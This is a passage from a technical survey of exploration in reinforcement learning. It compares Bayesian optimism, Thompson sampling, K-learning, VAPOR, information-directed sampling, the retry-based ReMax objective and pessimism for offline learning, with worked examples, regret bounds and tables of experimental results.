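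Suppose, for example, that E = η/√n and E_max = η. The reward is then (1 − 1/√n) r̄ + η/n. With η = 2, an action with an estimated reward of 0 gets 2 after one visit, 0.2 after ten and 0.02 after a hundred. An action with an estimated reward of 1 gets 2, 0.88 and 0.92 at the same visit counts. The blend is below the estimate whenever E is smaller than r̄, so the agent undervalues rewarding actions that are moderately familiar. This matters little in tasks where almost every reward is zero. In general, the agent needs a large η, and the theorem on sample complexity sets η high enough to keep E above the largest reward for many visits.

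Because the blend can undervalue actions, Ma and Lee prove only "quasi-optimism", meaning that the agent's value estimate can fall short of the best policy's value by a small, controlled amount. This is enough for strong guarantees in MDPs that never end and have discount factor γ. With high probability, regret over T steps is of order

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^{3/2} + S²A/(1 − γ)²,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the lower bound and dominates once T exceeds S³A/(1 − γ), which is 25 million steps for 50 states, two actions and γ = 0.99. They also bound the number of steps on which the policy is more than ε below the best. For small ε this matches the lower bound too, which they believe no earlier algorithm had achieved for such MDPs without a simulator that can start from any state.

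The blending contributes little to these rates. It reduces a constant in the bound on each step's regret from 4.5 to as little as 1.2, but only while the relevant actions are unfamiliar, so the reduction's share of the total shrinks toward zero.

The guarantees extend to a class of priors that includes Dirichlet priors on transitions with Gaussian priors on mean rewards, if the agent knows how noisy the rewards are. They can fail for the Normal-Gamma prior, which is used when the agent must also learn the noise level. In a deterministic environment, the estimated noise can drop to zero, and the uncertainty about the mean drops with it. Ma and Lee nevertheless used this prior in their experiments because it adapted better to tasks with different amounts of noise. They constructed a two-armed bandit in which an agent with a confidently wrong prior will, with high probability, keep choosing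 the worse arm indefinitely.

The table gives average total rewards over 1,000 steps and 500 seeds on two small standard tasks. Chain has five states, and actions sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. Loop is deterministic and has two loops of states. A single wrong step in the better loop sends the agent back to the start. RMAX assigns the largest possible reward to any action it has not tried often enough.

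| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Bonus based on posterior variance (VBRB) | 3,465 | – |
| Bonus of 1/√n (MBIE-EB) | 3,462 | – |
| Bonus of about 1/n (BEB) | 3,430 | 386 |
| Thompson sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| RMAX | 3,090 | 394 |
| Posterior means, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

EUBRL's lead over the next two methods on Chain is smaller than its own standard error of 16. Its advantage was clearer on larger problems. On DeepSea with random transitions and rewards, it solved the task more reliably than the other methods, and a version with a more exploratory prior succeeded in every run. It also did best on LazyChain, a new task in which the agent starts in the middle of a chain and receives a penalty of 1 for each move but none for standing still. The reward at the left end exactly offsets the penalties for getting there, so only going to the right end gives a positive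 total.

Thompson sampling scaled poorly on DeepSea in these tests, although it was among the best methods in O'Donoghue's. One reason may be that Ma and Lee count a run as successful only if the agent follows the best policy exactly for several episodes in a row. Thompson sampling draws a new MDP in every episode, so it can fail this criterion even when it usually collects the reward.

### High quantiles of the posterior

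A 95% quantile is the value that an unknown quantity falls below with probability 95%. Bayes-UCB, which Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier proposed for bandits in 2012, plays the arm whose posterior has the highest quantile at a chosen level. In the earlier example, the three arms had 600 successes in 1,000 pulls, 400 in 1,000 and 2 in 5. Their 95% quantiles are 0.63, 0.43 and 0.73, so the agent tries the third arm, as it does with the exponential utility at τ = 0.05.

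A quantile does not depend on how good the outcomes above it are. If an option has a 0.01 probability of giving a reward of 1 every round and otherwise gives 0 every round, its 95% quantile is 0, and would still be 0 if the reward were a million. Its exponential certainty equivalent does depend on the size of the reward. Raising the quantile level over time solves the problem of never trying the option, because at level 1 − 1/t the quantile becomes positive after round 100.

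Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *From Dirichlet to Rubin*, extend the idea to MDPs with an algorithm called Bayes-UCBVI. It assumes known rewards and works backwards through the episode:

Q̄ₗ(s, a) = r(s, a) + the κ-quantile of Σ p(s′) V̄ₗ₊₁(s′),

where p is a draw from the posterior over transitions and V̄ is the value of the best action in the next state. The level κ rises towards 1 as visits accumulate, but the posterior narrows fast enough for the optimism to shrink anyway.

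The prior makes the agent optimistic at first. For each action, the agent starts with a few imaginary transitions to an artificial state that gives a reward of 2 at every step, more than any real state can give. Suppose the agent has one imaginary outcome worth 1 and n real outcomes, all worth 0. At a fixed level of 95%, the quantile is 0.95 after one real outcome, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. If half of a hundred real outcomes had been worth 1, the quantile would be about 0.09 above their average, because noisy outcomes take longer to learn from. Count-based algorithms need complicated bonuses to adapt to the noise in this way.

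Tiapkin and colleagues prove a regret bound of order L√(SAT) up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound and is smaller than K-learning's by a factor of √L. It also holds with high probability in each MDP instead of on average over a prior. However, the bound reaches this rate only after about L³S³A episodes, which is 31 billion for 50-step episodes, 50 states and two actions. The theorem also requires more than 200 imaginary transitions per action if the agent plays a million episodes.

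The method extends to neural networks because a draw from this posterior is a randomly weighted average of the outcomes seen so far. The agent can train several networks on the same data, each with different random weights on the data points, and take a high quantile of their predictions. In tests, this performed about as well as Bootstrapped DQN.

### Is Thompson sampling risk-seeking?

Thompson sampling adds no bonus. Its draws for each arm average to the arm's posterior mean, so if the posterior is symmetric, they are pessimistic as often as they are optimistic. It explores because it plays each arm with the probability that the arm is best. The table compares it with K-learning on a choice between an arm with a Gaussian posterior and an arm with a known value of 0.5.

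| Uncertain arm | Played by Thompson sampling | Played by K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.1 | 2% | 13% |
| Mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.5 | 34% | 62% |
| Mean 0.7, standard deviation 0.1 | 98% | 89% |
| Mean 0.7, standard deviation 0.5 | 66% | 77% |

As uncertainty grows, Thompson sampling moves closer to playing both arms equally, so it plays a promising arm less often. If the uncertain arm has the lower mean, Thompson sampling never plays it more than half the time, whereas K-learning can. Thompson sampling is therefore not risk-seeking in the sense of valuing an uncertain payoff above its mean.

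It does satisfy a condition that risk-seeking agents share. For any event B, Jensen's inequality gives

E[X | B] ≤ τ log E[exp(X/τ) | B] ≤ C(X) − τ log P(B),

where C(X) is the exponential certainty equivalent. For a Gaussian, the best τ turns the right-hand side into μ + σ√(−2 log P(B)). O'Donoghue and Lattimore take B to be the event that arm a is the best, and average over arms:

E maxₐ Xₐ ≤ Σₐ p(a) [μₐ + σₐ√(−2 log p(a))],

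where p(a) is the probability that arm a is the best. They call a policy π optimistic if the right-hand side, with π in place of p, is still at least E maxₐ Xₐ. Thompson sampling always meets this condition in bandit problems, since its policy is p. With Gaussian-like priors and noise of unit scale, any agent that meets it in every round has Bayesian regret of at most √(2AT log A (1 + log T)).

Many policies satisfy the condition at first. In the earlier two-arm example, with means of 0.5 and 0.3 and variances of 0.01 and 0.25, a policy is optimistic if it plays the second, more uncertain arm between 9% and 83% of the time, which rules out the greedy policy because it never plays that arm. Once the second arm's variance falls to 0.01, the range is about 0.1% to 56%, and it keeps narrowing towards always playing the best arm as data arrive.

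Thompson sampling is difficult in practice because it requires draws from the correct posterior. O'Donoghue and Lattimore cite a result that even small errors in the draws can make regret grow linearly. Their alternative, variational Bayesian optimistic sampling (VBOS), chooses the policy that maximises the right-hand side above. It needs only the certainty equivalents, or upper bounds on them. VBOS is the version of K-learning mentioned earlier that gives each arm its own τ.

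### VAPOR: the probability that the best policy goes there

In an MDP, the probability that an action is best in a given state is a poor guide to exploration. Tarbouriech and colleagues show this with their chain, whose last state gives a reward of +1 or −1. Continuing is the best action with probability one half in every state, so an agent that samples its action from these probabilities separately in each state leaves the chain as early as soft Q-learning does.

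The mistake is to ignore how the agent reached a state. Going two steps and then leaving cannot be the best plan, whatever the last reward is. If the best policy visits the second state, the last reward must be +1, and the agent should continue to the end. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore work with the probability that the best policy both reaches a state and takes a given action there. An agent that follows these probabilities goes right from the start half the time and then always continues, so it takes two episodes on average to reach the end. Thompson sampling also takes two on average, because it keeps the same draw for the whole episode.

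Computing these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible. Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with an algorithm called VAPOR, which applies the inequality for E[X | B] to every state and action. If the transitions are known, it chooses visit probabilities λ(s, a) that some policy could produce, to maximise

Σ λ(s, a) [ r̄(s, a) + σ(s, a)√(−2 log λ(s, a)) ].

This is a concave problem that standard solvers can handle. The bonus shrinks with σ and is larger for state-action pairs the agent plans to visit rarely. It is 1.2σ when the visit probability is one half and 3.0σ when it is 1%. In effect, each state-action pair has its own risk parameter, σ/√(−2 log λ), whereas K-learning uses one τ everywhere. On the chain, VAPOR always goes right and reaches the end in the first episode.

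Tarbouriech and colleagues prove a regret bound for VAPOR that also covers unknown transitions, and report that a neural-network version outperformed earlier methods on DeepSea and Atari. They also show that Thompson sampling and K-learning can be derived from the same probabilities.

### Paying for information

All these methods explore an action because that action itself might be good, so they can miss actions that are useful only for what they reveal. Suppose one of 100 arms always pays 1 and the others pay nothing, and the agent can also use a round, earning nothing, to find out which arm pays. Thompson sampling never chooses this query, because it is never the best-paying action. It tries the arms one by one and fails 49.5 times on average before finding the one that pays. K-learning chooses the query with probability below 1% in the first round, because the query's reward is known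 to be 0 and gets no premium.

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, handles this case. In each round, it picks the policy that minimises

(expected regret)² / (information gained about which action is best),

where information is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief. Asking has an expected regret of 1 and yields log 100 = 4.6 units of information, for a ratio of 0.22. Trying an arm has an expected regret of 0.99 but yields only 0.056 units, for a ratio of 17.5. The agent asks at once and loses 1 in total. A screen of random images has no appeal, since it reveals nothing about the best action.

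If the information ratio never exceeds Γ, regret over T rounds is at most √(ΓHT), where H is the entropy of the agent's initial belief about the best action. The agent cannot gain more information than it lacked at the start, which limits how often it can have high regret. For Thompson sampling with A arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy proved that the ratio is at most A/2. Information-directed sampling minimises the ratio, so its bound is at least as good.

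The ratio doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. In the earlier problem with a safe reward of 0.5 and an unknown option that, with probability 0.4, gives 1 every round, the agent tries the unknown option even in the last round, and gets 0.1 less on average than it would from the safe option. Bonuses and samples also have the advantage of not requiring information gains, which take a lot of computation in large MDPs.

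### Games, where a pessimistic draw is costly

In the game from the K-learning section, an opponent exploits Thompson sampling's pessimistic draws. In column 1, the learner's reward is r in row 1 and 0 in row 2. In column 2, it is 0 in row 1 and −1 in row 2. Only the opponent knows whether r is 1 or −1.

The earlier example assumed r = 1, in which case the learner should always play column 1. If r = −1, it should mix the columns equally, which gives −0.5 against either row. The table shows how far each learner falls below the value of the game if the opponent plays as well as it can.

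| | r = 1 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the game | 0 | −0.5 |
| K-learning's loss | 0 | 0.5, once |
| Thompson sampling's loss | 0.25 per round on average, forever | At most 0.5 in total |

K-learning starts by playing column 1 in both cases. If r = −1, the opponent can punish this by playing row 1, but this reveals r, and the learner switches to the equal mix. (For r = 1, O'Donoghue and Lattimore give 0.25 as Thompson sampling's loss in a round with a pessimistic draw. The loss in such a round is actually 0.5, and 0.25 is the average over all rounds.)

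An optimistic learner is safe because it observes the results of its mistakes and can correct them. If it overestimates every cell, it also overestimates the value of the game, and expects at least that much whichever row the opponent picks. Its average payoff can fall below the true value only if the cells it observes have lower payoffs than it expected, and it then uses those observations to correct its estimates. With m rows and k columns there are only mk cells to correct, which leads to the regret bound of order √(mkT) given earlier.

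O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the learners on random games with ten actions and five outcomes over 1,000 rounds. In one test, the outcomes came from a distribution that changed every 50 rounds. In the other, an opponent who knew the payoffs and the learner's policy chose the worst outcome for the learner. The last learner in the table treated the game as an ordinary bandit problem.

| Learner | Negative rewards (nature) | Mean reward (nature) | Negative rewards (opponent) | Mean reward (opponent) |
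|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-learning | 0.7% | 0.94 | 5.1% | 0.42 |
| UCB | 3.4% | 1.00 | 18.8% | 0.30 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.3% | 0.79 | 37.4% | 0.03 |
| Thompson sampling, ignoring the game | 15.9% | 1.16 | 100% | −1.70 |

Planning for the worst outcome reduces the learner's reward when nobody is choosing outcomes to hurt it. The last learner received the most reward against nature. Thompson sampling also did reasonably well at rock-paper-scissors when both players used it and had the same information, so the failure requires an opponent who knows more.

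Constrained problems have the same structure. Suppose an agent has to maximise one unknown average reward while keeping several others above zero. O'Donoghue and Lattimore rewrite this as a game in which the opponent sets a penalty for each constraint and raises it when the agent's policy violates that constraint. In a random problem with 50 actions and 25 constraints, VBOS and K-learning reduced their violations towards zero. Thompson sampling's violations levelled off above zero, and its regret appeared to grow linearly. This evidence comes from a single problem with eight seeds, and there is no proof that Thompson sampling must fail on constrained problems.

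### Optimism about teammates

With a cooperative partner, the danger is too much caution. Suppose two agents share the following reward and each chooses one of three actions.

| | Teammate plays A | Teammate plays B | Teammate plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Agent plays B | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent plays C | −10 | 2 | 2 |

If the teammate chooses at random, A is worth −3.3 on average and B is worth −2. A risk-neutral agent therefore moves away from A, which makes A even worse for its teammate, and both end up with 2 instead of 10. Researchers call this relative overgeneralization.

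Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average over actions with a risk-seeking value. They start from convex risk measures, a family of rules from finance for scoring uncertain payoffs. A duality theorem expresses each of these as a best case with a penalty. For the exponential utility with β = 1/τ, it gives

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ π(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)) = max over π̂ of { Σₐ π̂(a | s) Q(s, a) − KL(π̂ ‖ π)/β },

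where a is the joint action of all agents and π is their current joint policy. The agents value their policy as if they could switch to a better one, π̂, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. In the example, β = 0.5 makes A worth 7.8 and B worth 1.2, as if the teammate were almost certain to choose A. The agent prefers A for any β above about 0.041.

This uncertainty is not epistemic by the definitions used so far. The distribution inside the logarithm is the agents' current policy, not a posterior, so the premium would persist however long the agent watched a teammate that kept choosing at random. An agent with utility over models would learn that its teammate plays each action a third of the time, so its premium would vanish and it would choose B. The extra value on A helps because the teammate is also learning, and its future behaviour depends on what the agent does now. This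 extra value disappears when all the agents' policies become deterministic.

The equations add no bonus for randomness in the environment, because Q averages over next states in the ordinary way. But the version that learns from samples applies the exponential to each observed next state, so it would also reward noise if transitions were random. Zhang and colleagues therefore derive it only for deterministic transitions.

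They prove that, among deterministic policies, the points where their gradient method can stop are exactly the Nash equilibria, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Both all-A and all-B are equilibria in the example, so this result does not guarantee that the method reaches the better one. In a small gridworld with exact values, risk-neutral agents mostly settled on a safe but inferior position, while optimistic agents found the best one. On a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 over ten seeds, against 167.9 for an earlier optimistic method and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. The standard deviations were between 1.6 and 4.1, so this test is weak evidence of an improvement.

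## Valuing the best of several attempts

An agent that will act only once has no reason to explore. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, build an objective on this observation. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy as if the agent could make M attempts and keep the best one:

J(π) = E[max(θ(A₁), …, θ(A_M))].

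Here θ is one draw of all the arms' average rewards from the posterior, and A₁ to A_M are arms drawn independently from the policy π. The attempts are imaginary. In each round the agent finds the policy with the highest J, plays a single arm drawn from it, and updates its posterior. An arm drawn twice among the attempts has the same value both times, so repeating it gains nothing. Koyamada and co-authors proposed the objective in a 2022 preprint.

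### Why the best policy is random

In the first example, one of two arms pays 1 every time and the other pays 0. Arm 1 is the good one with probability 0.75. If the policy plays arm 1 with probability p, all M attempts miss arm 1 with probability (1 − p)^M and miss the other arm with probability p^M, so

J(p) = 0.75(1 − (1 − p)^M) + 0.25(1 − p^M).

For M = 1 this is 0.25 + 0.5p, and the agent should always play arm 1. For larger M, setting the derivative to zero gives

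(p/(1 − p))^{M−1} = 3.

The best p is therefore 0.75 for M = 2 and about 0.63 for M = 3, and it approaches 0.5 as M grows. For M = 2, the best policy scores 0.81, while always playing arm 1 scores 0.75.

One play reveals which arm is good. After that, always playing the good arm scores 1, which no set of attempts can beat, so the best policy is deterministic for every M. The agent stops exploring even if M stays the same.

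The same calculation works for any two arms. Let G₁₂ = E[max(θ₁ − θ₂, 0)] be the expected improvement of arm 1 over arm 2. The attempts fall short of the better arm only if they all land on the worse one, which leads to

(p/(1 − p))^{M−1} = G₁₂/G₂₁.

The difference G₁₂ − G₂₁ equals the difference between the posterior means, so the arm with the higher mean always gets at least half the plays.

A second example shows the effect of the upper tail. One arm always pays 2. The other either always pays α, with probability 1/α, or always pays nothing, so its mean is 1 for any α. With M = 2, the agent ignores the second arm if α is 2 or less, and otherwise plays it with probability (α − 2)/(3α − 4), which is 25% at α = 4 and 31% at α = 10. A low payoff from the second arm does little harm when the other attempt may pick the first arm, whereas a payoff above 2 raises the maximum. A softmax rule, which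 depends only on the means, would play the second arm 27% of the time at every α.

Two arms with equal means always get half the plays each, however uncertain either one is. With three or more, the more uncertain arms get more plays. For three Gaussian arms that share a mean and have standard deviations of 0, 0.5 and 1, the best policy at M = 2 plays them 23%, 33% and 44% of the time.

Since max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2, the ReMax objective at M = 2 equals the expected reward plus half the average gap between the rewards of two attempts. The second term is a bonus for the policy as a whole, not for any one arm. Nishimori and colleagues describe ReMax as exploring without a bonus, which is true of the objective as they write it.

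### Balancing expected improvements

*Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-arm condition to any number of arms. Under the best policy, every arm the agent plays has the same expected improvement over the best of the other M − 1 attempts, and no unplayed arm has a higher one. If one arm had a higher expected improvement, shifting probability towards it would raise J.

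The term "expected improvement" comes from Bayesian optimisation, the search for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. There it means how much a new evaluation should improve on the best result so far. ReMax instead compares an imaginary attempt with the others in the same round.

The balance can leave an arm with no plays at all. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the case where exactly one of several arms pays. If wₐ is the probability that arm a is the one, the agent plays the k most probable arms, each with probability

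1 − (k − 1) wₐ^{−1/(M−1)} / Σ w_b^{−1/(M−1)},

where the sum runs over those k arms and k is as large as it can be without making any of these probabilities zero or negative. With three arms and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, M = 2 gives plays of 67%, 33% and 0%. At M = 4 they are 51%, 38% and 11%.

### From arms to states

In an MDP, an attempt would mean returning to the same state and continuing to the end of the episode. The 2022 preprint did this with a simulator that the agent could reset. Nishimori and colleagues instead use estimated action values Q(s, a), so the agent can compare attempts without making them. The objective in state s is the expected maximum of Q(s, A₁), …, Q(s, A_M), averaged over the agent's uncertainty about Q.

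For a given set of action values there is an exact formula. Sort the K values from highest to lowest as q₁, …, q_K, and let Cⱼ be the probability that the policy picks one of the top j actions. Then

E max = q₁ − Σⱼ (qⱼ − qⱼ₊₁)(1 − Cⱼ)^M,

with the sum running from 1 to K − 1. Each term is the loss from dropping one place in the ranking, times the probability that every attempt misses the top j actions. For example, suppose the values are 3, 2 and 0 and the policy picks them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The result is 3 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.6 at M = 1, the ordinary mean, and 3 − 0.64 − 0.18 = 2.18 at M = 2.

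The formula also works when M is not a whole number, so a continuous parameter m can replace it. In this example, m = 1.2 gives 1.76, a milder push than a full second attempt.

The number of attempts, m, affects learning even when there is no uncertainty. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the agent picks the better one with probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^m, whose slope is m(1 − p)^{m−1}. At p = 0.9, the slope is 1 for m = 1 but 0.2 for m = 2. The best policy is still p = 1, but the agent approaches it more slowly and keeps trying the worse action in the meantime. This exploration is undirected because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows.

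*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (Nishimori and Parmas, 2026) finds a similar effect when actions are real numbers. Suppose the reward for action a is −a² and the policy is Gaussian with mean μ and a small standard deviation σ. Ordinary policy gradients shrink σ. With M = 2, the objective rises with σ at a rate of about 1.13|μ|, so the policy becomes more random as long as μ is not 0. The optimum stays at μ = 0 and σ = 0, whereas an entropy bonus would move it to a positive σ. On continuous control tasks, the paper's agent performed about as well as a standard one with an entropy bonus.

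### RePPO and its results

RePPO applies ReMax to PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. Its gradient weights each action by its expected improvement over the other m − 1 attempts, which the agent estimates from a single episode's return.

RePPO has no posterior over Q. The critic's estimates change during training, and Nishimori and colleagues treat its output at each update as a sample from the distribution over Q. This is a weak substitute because the critic can drift when the policy changes or the learning rate is high, even in states the agent has visited thousands of times, and it may barely change in states the agent has never seen. Nishimori and colleagues leave ensembles and other explicit models of uncertainty to future work.

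Estimating expected improvement from single returns causes another problem, because improvement is a convex function of the return. Suppose an action returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and the alternative is worth 0.5. The action is no better on average, but its measured improvement averages 0.25. The estimate can therefore favor an action only because its returns are noisy, as happened in Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's algorithm with one simulated episode per model.

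On MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, RePPO with m between 1.2 and 1.4 scored higher overall than PPO with either an entropy bonus or a novelty bonus. Its policy also stayed more random than that of PPO with the entropy bonus. PQN, a Q-learning method, matched RePPO's median score but not its mean. Some of the difference between RePPO and PPO may come from λ, which was 0.8 for RePPO instead of 0.95, so its return estimates relied on the critic sooner.

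Craftax is a larger survival game with long-term goals. The table shows the average score over five seeds after a billion steps, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| RePPO, m = 1.2 | 11.87 | 0.16 |
| PPO with action values and entropy bonus | 11.85 | 0.26 |
| PPO with novelty and entropy bonuses | 11.68 | 0.30 |
| RePPO, m = 1.4 | 10.79 | 0.19 |
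| PPO with novelty bonus only | 9.62 | 1.54 |
| PPO with action values, no bonus | 9.31 | 0.93 |

RePPO thus only matched an entropy bonus here, and a small increase in m lowered performance by about a point. On ten Atari games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, m = 0.9 and m = 1 did best, and PPO did better without its entropy bonus. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that these games may need little exploration. They also say that RePPO's behaviour looked more like random variation than deep exploration, as one would expect from an agent that has no measure of its ignorance.

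### Regret bounds

The case for ReMax is stronger when the agent has a real posterior. In the original bandit tests, which used ten arms and 1,000 rounds, its regret was comparable to that of Thompson sampling and UCB. Tong and colleagues then proved regret bounds for Gaussian rewards with unit variance, assuming that the agent finds the exact best policy in every round.

The first bound grows like √((M − 1)KT log T) for K arms and T rounds. It holds for any fixed set of arms with a single best one, but it includes a factor of log(2/ε)/ε³, where ε is at most a fifth of the gap between the best and second-best arms. This factor grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so the bound gives no uniform guarantee over all problems, unlike the worst-case bounds for UCB. With three arms, M = 2 and gaps of 0.5, the factor is about 3,000. Even if the unspecified constant in the bound were 1, the bound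 would be too large to be useful before round 540 million.

The second bound is much sharper but applies only in the long run, when all the arms have different means. If Δⱼ is the gap between arm j and the best arm, regret is at most about

2(M − 1) log T × Σⱼ 1/Δⱼ.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no consistently good algorithm can achieve lower regret than 2 log T × Σⱼ 1/Δⱼ asymptotically, so ReMax is asymptotically optimal for M = 2.

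The two-arm condition shows where the factor M − 1 comes from. After n plays of a worse arm, its expected improvement over a well-known best arm is roughly exp(−nΔ²/2). The agent plays the worse arm with probability about equal to the (M − 1)th root of this, exp(−nΔ²/(2(M − 1))). That probability falls to 1/T only when n reaches 2(M − 1) log T/Δ², so the agent gives up on bad arms more slowly when it has more attempts.

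In a test with 16 arms spaced 0.1 apart, M = 3 had the lowest regret after 20,000 rounds, and M = 2 was close to Thompson sampling. By 100 million rounds, regret was rising faster for M = 3 and M = 4 than for M = 2, in line with the theorem. These runs used an approximate optimiser, which had a regret of 341 in a separate comparison over 20,000 rounds at M = 2, against 309 for the exact solution.

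### When the best arm looks bad

The √T term in the first bound comes from rounds in which the agent underestimates the best arm. The agent then plays that arm rarely or not at all, so the estimate of its value doesn't improve.

Tong and colleagues give an example with three arms whose true means are 1.5, 1 and 1. Each arm has 16 observations, but bad luck has left the best arm with an estimate of 0.8. If the estimates of the other two stay at 1, ReMax with M = 2 gives the best arm no plays until each of the others has about 43. The two tied arms still offer some improvement over each other, and ReMax plays the best arm again only when that improvement has shrunk enough.

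When two arms are tied, this mutual improvement falls like 1/√n. When their means differ, it eventually falls exponentially, which is why the sharper theorem requires distinct means. In the simulations, the agent returned to the best arm sooner when the means of the other two were further apart.

A very unlucky first reward can still delay the agent's return to the best arm for a long time. In another test, the arms had means of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent took tens of rounds on average to return to the best arm when that arm's first reward was in its lowest 1%, and millions when the reward was at the one-in-ten-million level. The average wait grew slightly more slowly than the rarity of the first reward, which is consistent with a finite average wait overall.

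A larger M reduced the regret from underestimation in these experiments, but it did not always reduce total regret, because the agent also more often played arms that really were worse.

### Is ReMax risk-seeking?

ReMax is not risk-seeking in the utility sense. If a policy always plays the same uncertain arm, all M attempts have the same value, and J is the arm's mean. An agent with a convex utility over models would value that arm above its mean.

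The two objectives also lead to different kinds of policy. With a convex utility U, the value E U(Σ π(a)θₐ) is a convex function of the policy, so some single arm always maximises it. J is concave in the policy, so mixing arms can be best. K-learning also mixes arms, but it does so because of its entropy term.

ReMax is risk-seeking in a different sense. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the expected maximum is a distortion risk measure, which reweights the quantiles of a distribution instead of applying a utility function to its outcomes. The expected maximum of M attempts gives the quantile at level u a weight of Mu^{M−1}. At M = 2, the top quantile has a weight of 2, the median 1 and the bottom 0. *OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim et al., 2026) treats this measure as one member of a family that also includes CVaR, which puts all its weight on the worst outcomes.

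However, ReMax reweights the distribution that comes from the agent's own random choice of arm within a single draw of θ, and then takes an ordinary average over the posterior. Utility over models instead has its curvature across models.

The table shows how often each method plays the second of two arms. The first two rows use the Gaussian example from the K-learning section, where the first arm has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01. In the last two rows, the first arm always gives a reward of 2.

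| Second arm | ReMax, M = 2 | Thompson sampling | K-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.3, variance 0.25 | 27% | 35% | 61% |
| Mean 0.3, variance 0.01 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Pays 3 with probability 1/3 | 20% | 33% | 64% |
| Pays 10 with probability 1/10 | 31% | 10% | 62% |

At M = 2, ReMax explores less than Thompson sampling in the first three rows and more in the last. Thompson sampling uses only the probability that an arm is the best, so it plays the long shot one time in ten however large the prize. ReMax also accounts for how much better the arm might be. K-learning explores the most in every row.

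K-learning also uses each arm's uncertainty separately, whereas ReMax and Thompson sampling use the joint posterior. Suppose the values of both arms depend on the same unknown number, and the first arm's value is always 0.2 higher. The second arm is worse whatever the agent learns, so ReMax and Thompson sampling never play it. K-learning, as O'Donoghue defines it, still sometimes plays it.

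## Caution about the unknown: epistemic risk aversion

Making the risk parameter τ negative turns the bonus for uncertainty into a penalty. An agent with this penalty may never learn about what it avoids, as with option B, the coin that always lands the same unknown way. The penalty is a poor choice for an agent with many rounds ahead, but it makes more sense if the agent can't collect more data or can't recover from a bad result.

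### Planning for the worst plausible model

Let V(m) be a policy's expected return in model m, let p be the posterior over models, and write κ for −τ. The certainty equivalent over models is then

−κ log E exp(−V(m)/κ) = min over q of { Σ q(m) V(m) + κ KL(q ‖ p) }.

The agent plans as if an adversary could shift the posterior towards bad models but incurred a penalty for the shift. For option B at κ = 1, the adversary lowers the probability of the good coin from 0.5 to 0.27. The expected payoff is then 0.27, and adding the penalty of 0.11 gives the value of 0.38 given earlier.

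As κ falls to zero, shifting becomes free and only the worst model counts. A robust MDP uses this extreme. The designer chooses a set of plausible models, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π, min over m in the set, of V(m).

Song and colleagues trace the approach to two 2005 papers, one by Nilim and El Ghaoui and one by Iyengar. It replaces the average over next states in the Bellman equation with the lowest average that any plausible set of transition probabilities gives. Suppose the agent in camp knows that the ridge gives a reward of 3, but knows only that walking succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9. Walking is worth between 1.8 and 2.8, so a robust agent stays in camp for a sure 2. It would walk only if it could rule out every success probability below 0.5.

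The recursion works if the worst-case transition probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action. This assumption makes planning tractable but overly cautious, because every transition can be at its worst at the same time, and small uncertainties add up over many steps.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

The case for pessimism is best understood in offline learning, where the agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset without trying any actions itself. Typical datasets include doctors' records and recordings of human drivers.

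Suppose the data contain 1,000 trials of one arm that succeeds 70% of the time, and two trials each of ten other arms that succeed 50% of the time. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten succeeded both times. The table shows how three agents would then rate the arms. An arm's true success rate is above or below its observed rate by more than the margin with probability at most 1%.

| Score | Arm with 1,000 trials | Arm with 2 successes in 2 | Arm with 0 in 2 |
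|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rate plus margin | 0.75 | 2.07 | 1.07 |
| Rate minus margin | 0.65 | −0.07 | −1.07 |

Only the pessimistic agent picks the good arm. The greedy and optimistic agents both pick a worse one and lose 0.2 per round for as long as their policies are in use. If the optimistic agent were learning online, it would soon correct its mistake, because each pull of the bad arm would shrink that arm's margin.

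Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem spurious correlation, where an option unrelated to the best policy looks good by chance. Their algorithm is ordinary value iteration with a penalty for uncertainty, which is the usual exploration bonus with its sign flipped.

A bandit example shows why the sign should flip. Suppose the estimate for each arm a is within bₐ of its true mean. An agent that picks the arm with the highest estimate plus bₐ, as UCB does, loses at most twice the chosen arm's b. An agent that picks the arm with the highest estimate minus bₐ loses at most twice the best arm's b. The first bound is useful online, where every pull shrinks the chosen arm's b. Offline, that b never shrinks and may be very large. The second bound depends only on how well the data cover the best arm, no matter how many other arms are poorly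 covered.

Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for MDPs. Let ι(s, a) be the correct one-step backup of the agent's value estimates minus its estimate for the action, so ι is positive where the estimate is too low. If the agent acts greedily on its estimates, then

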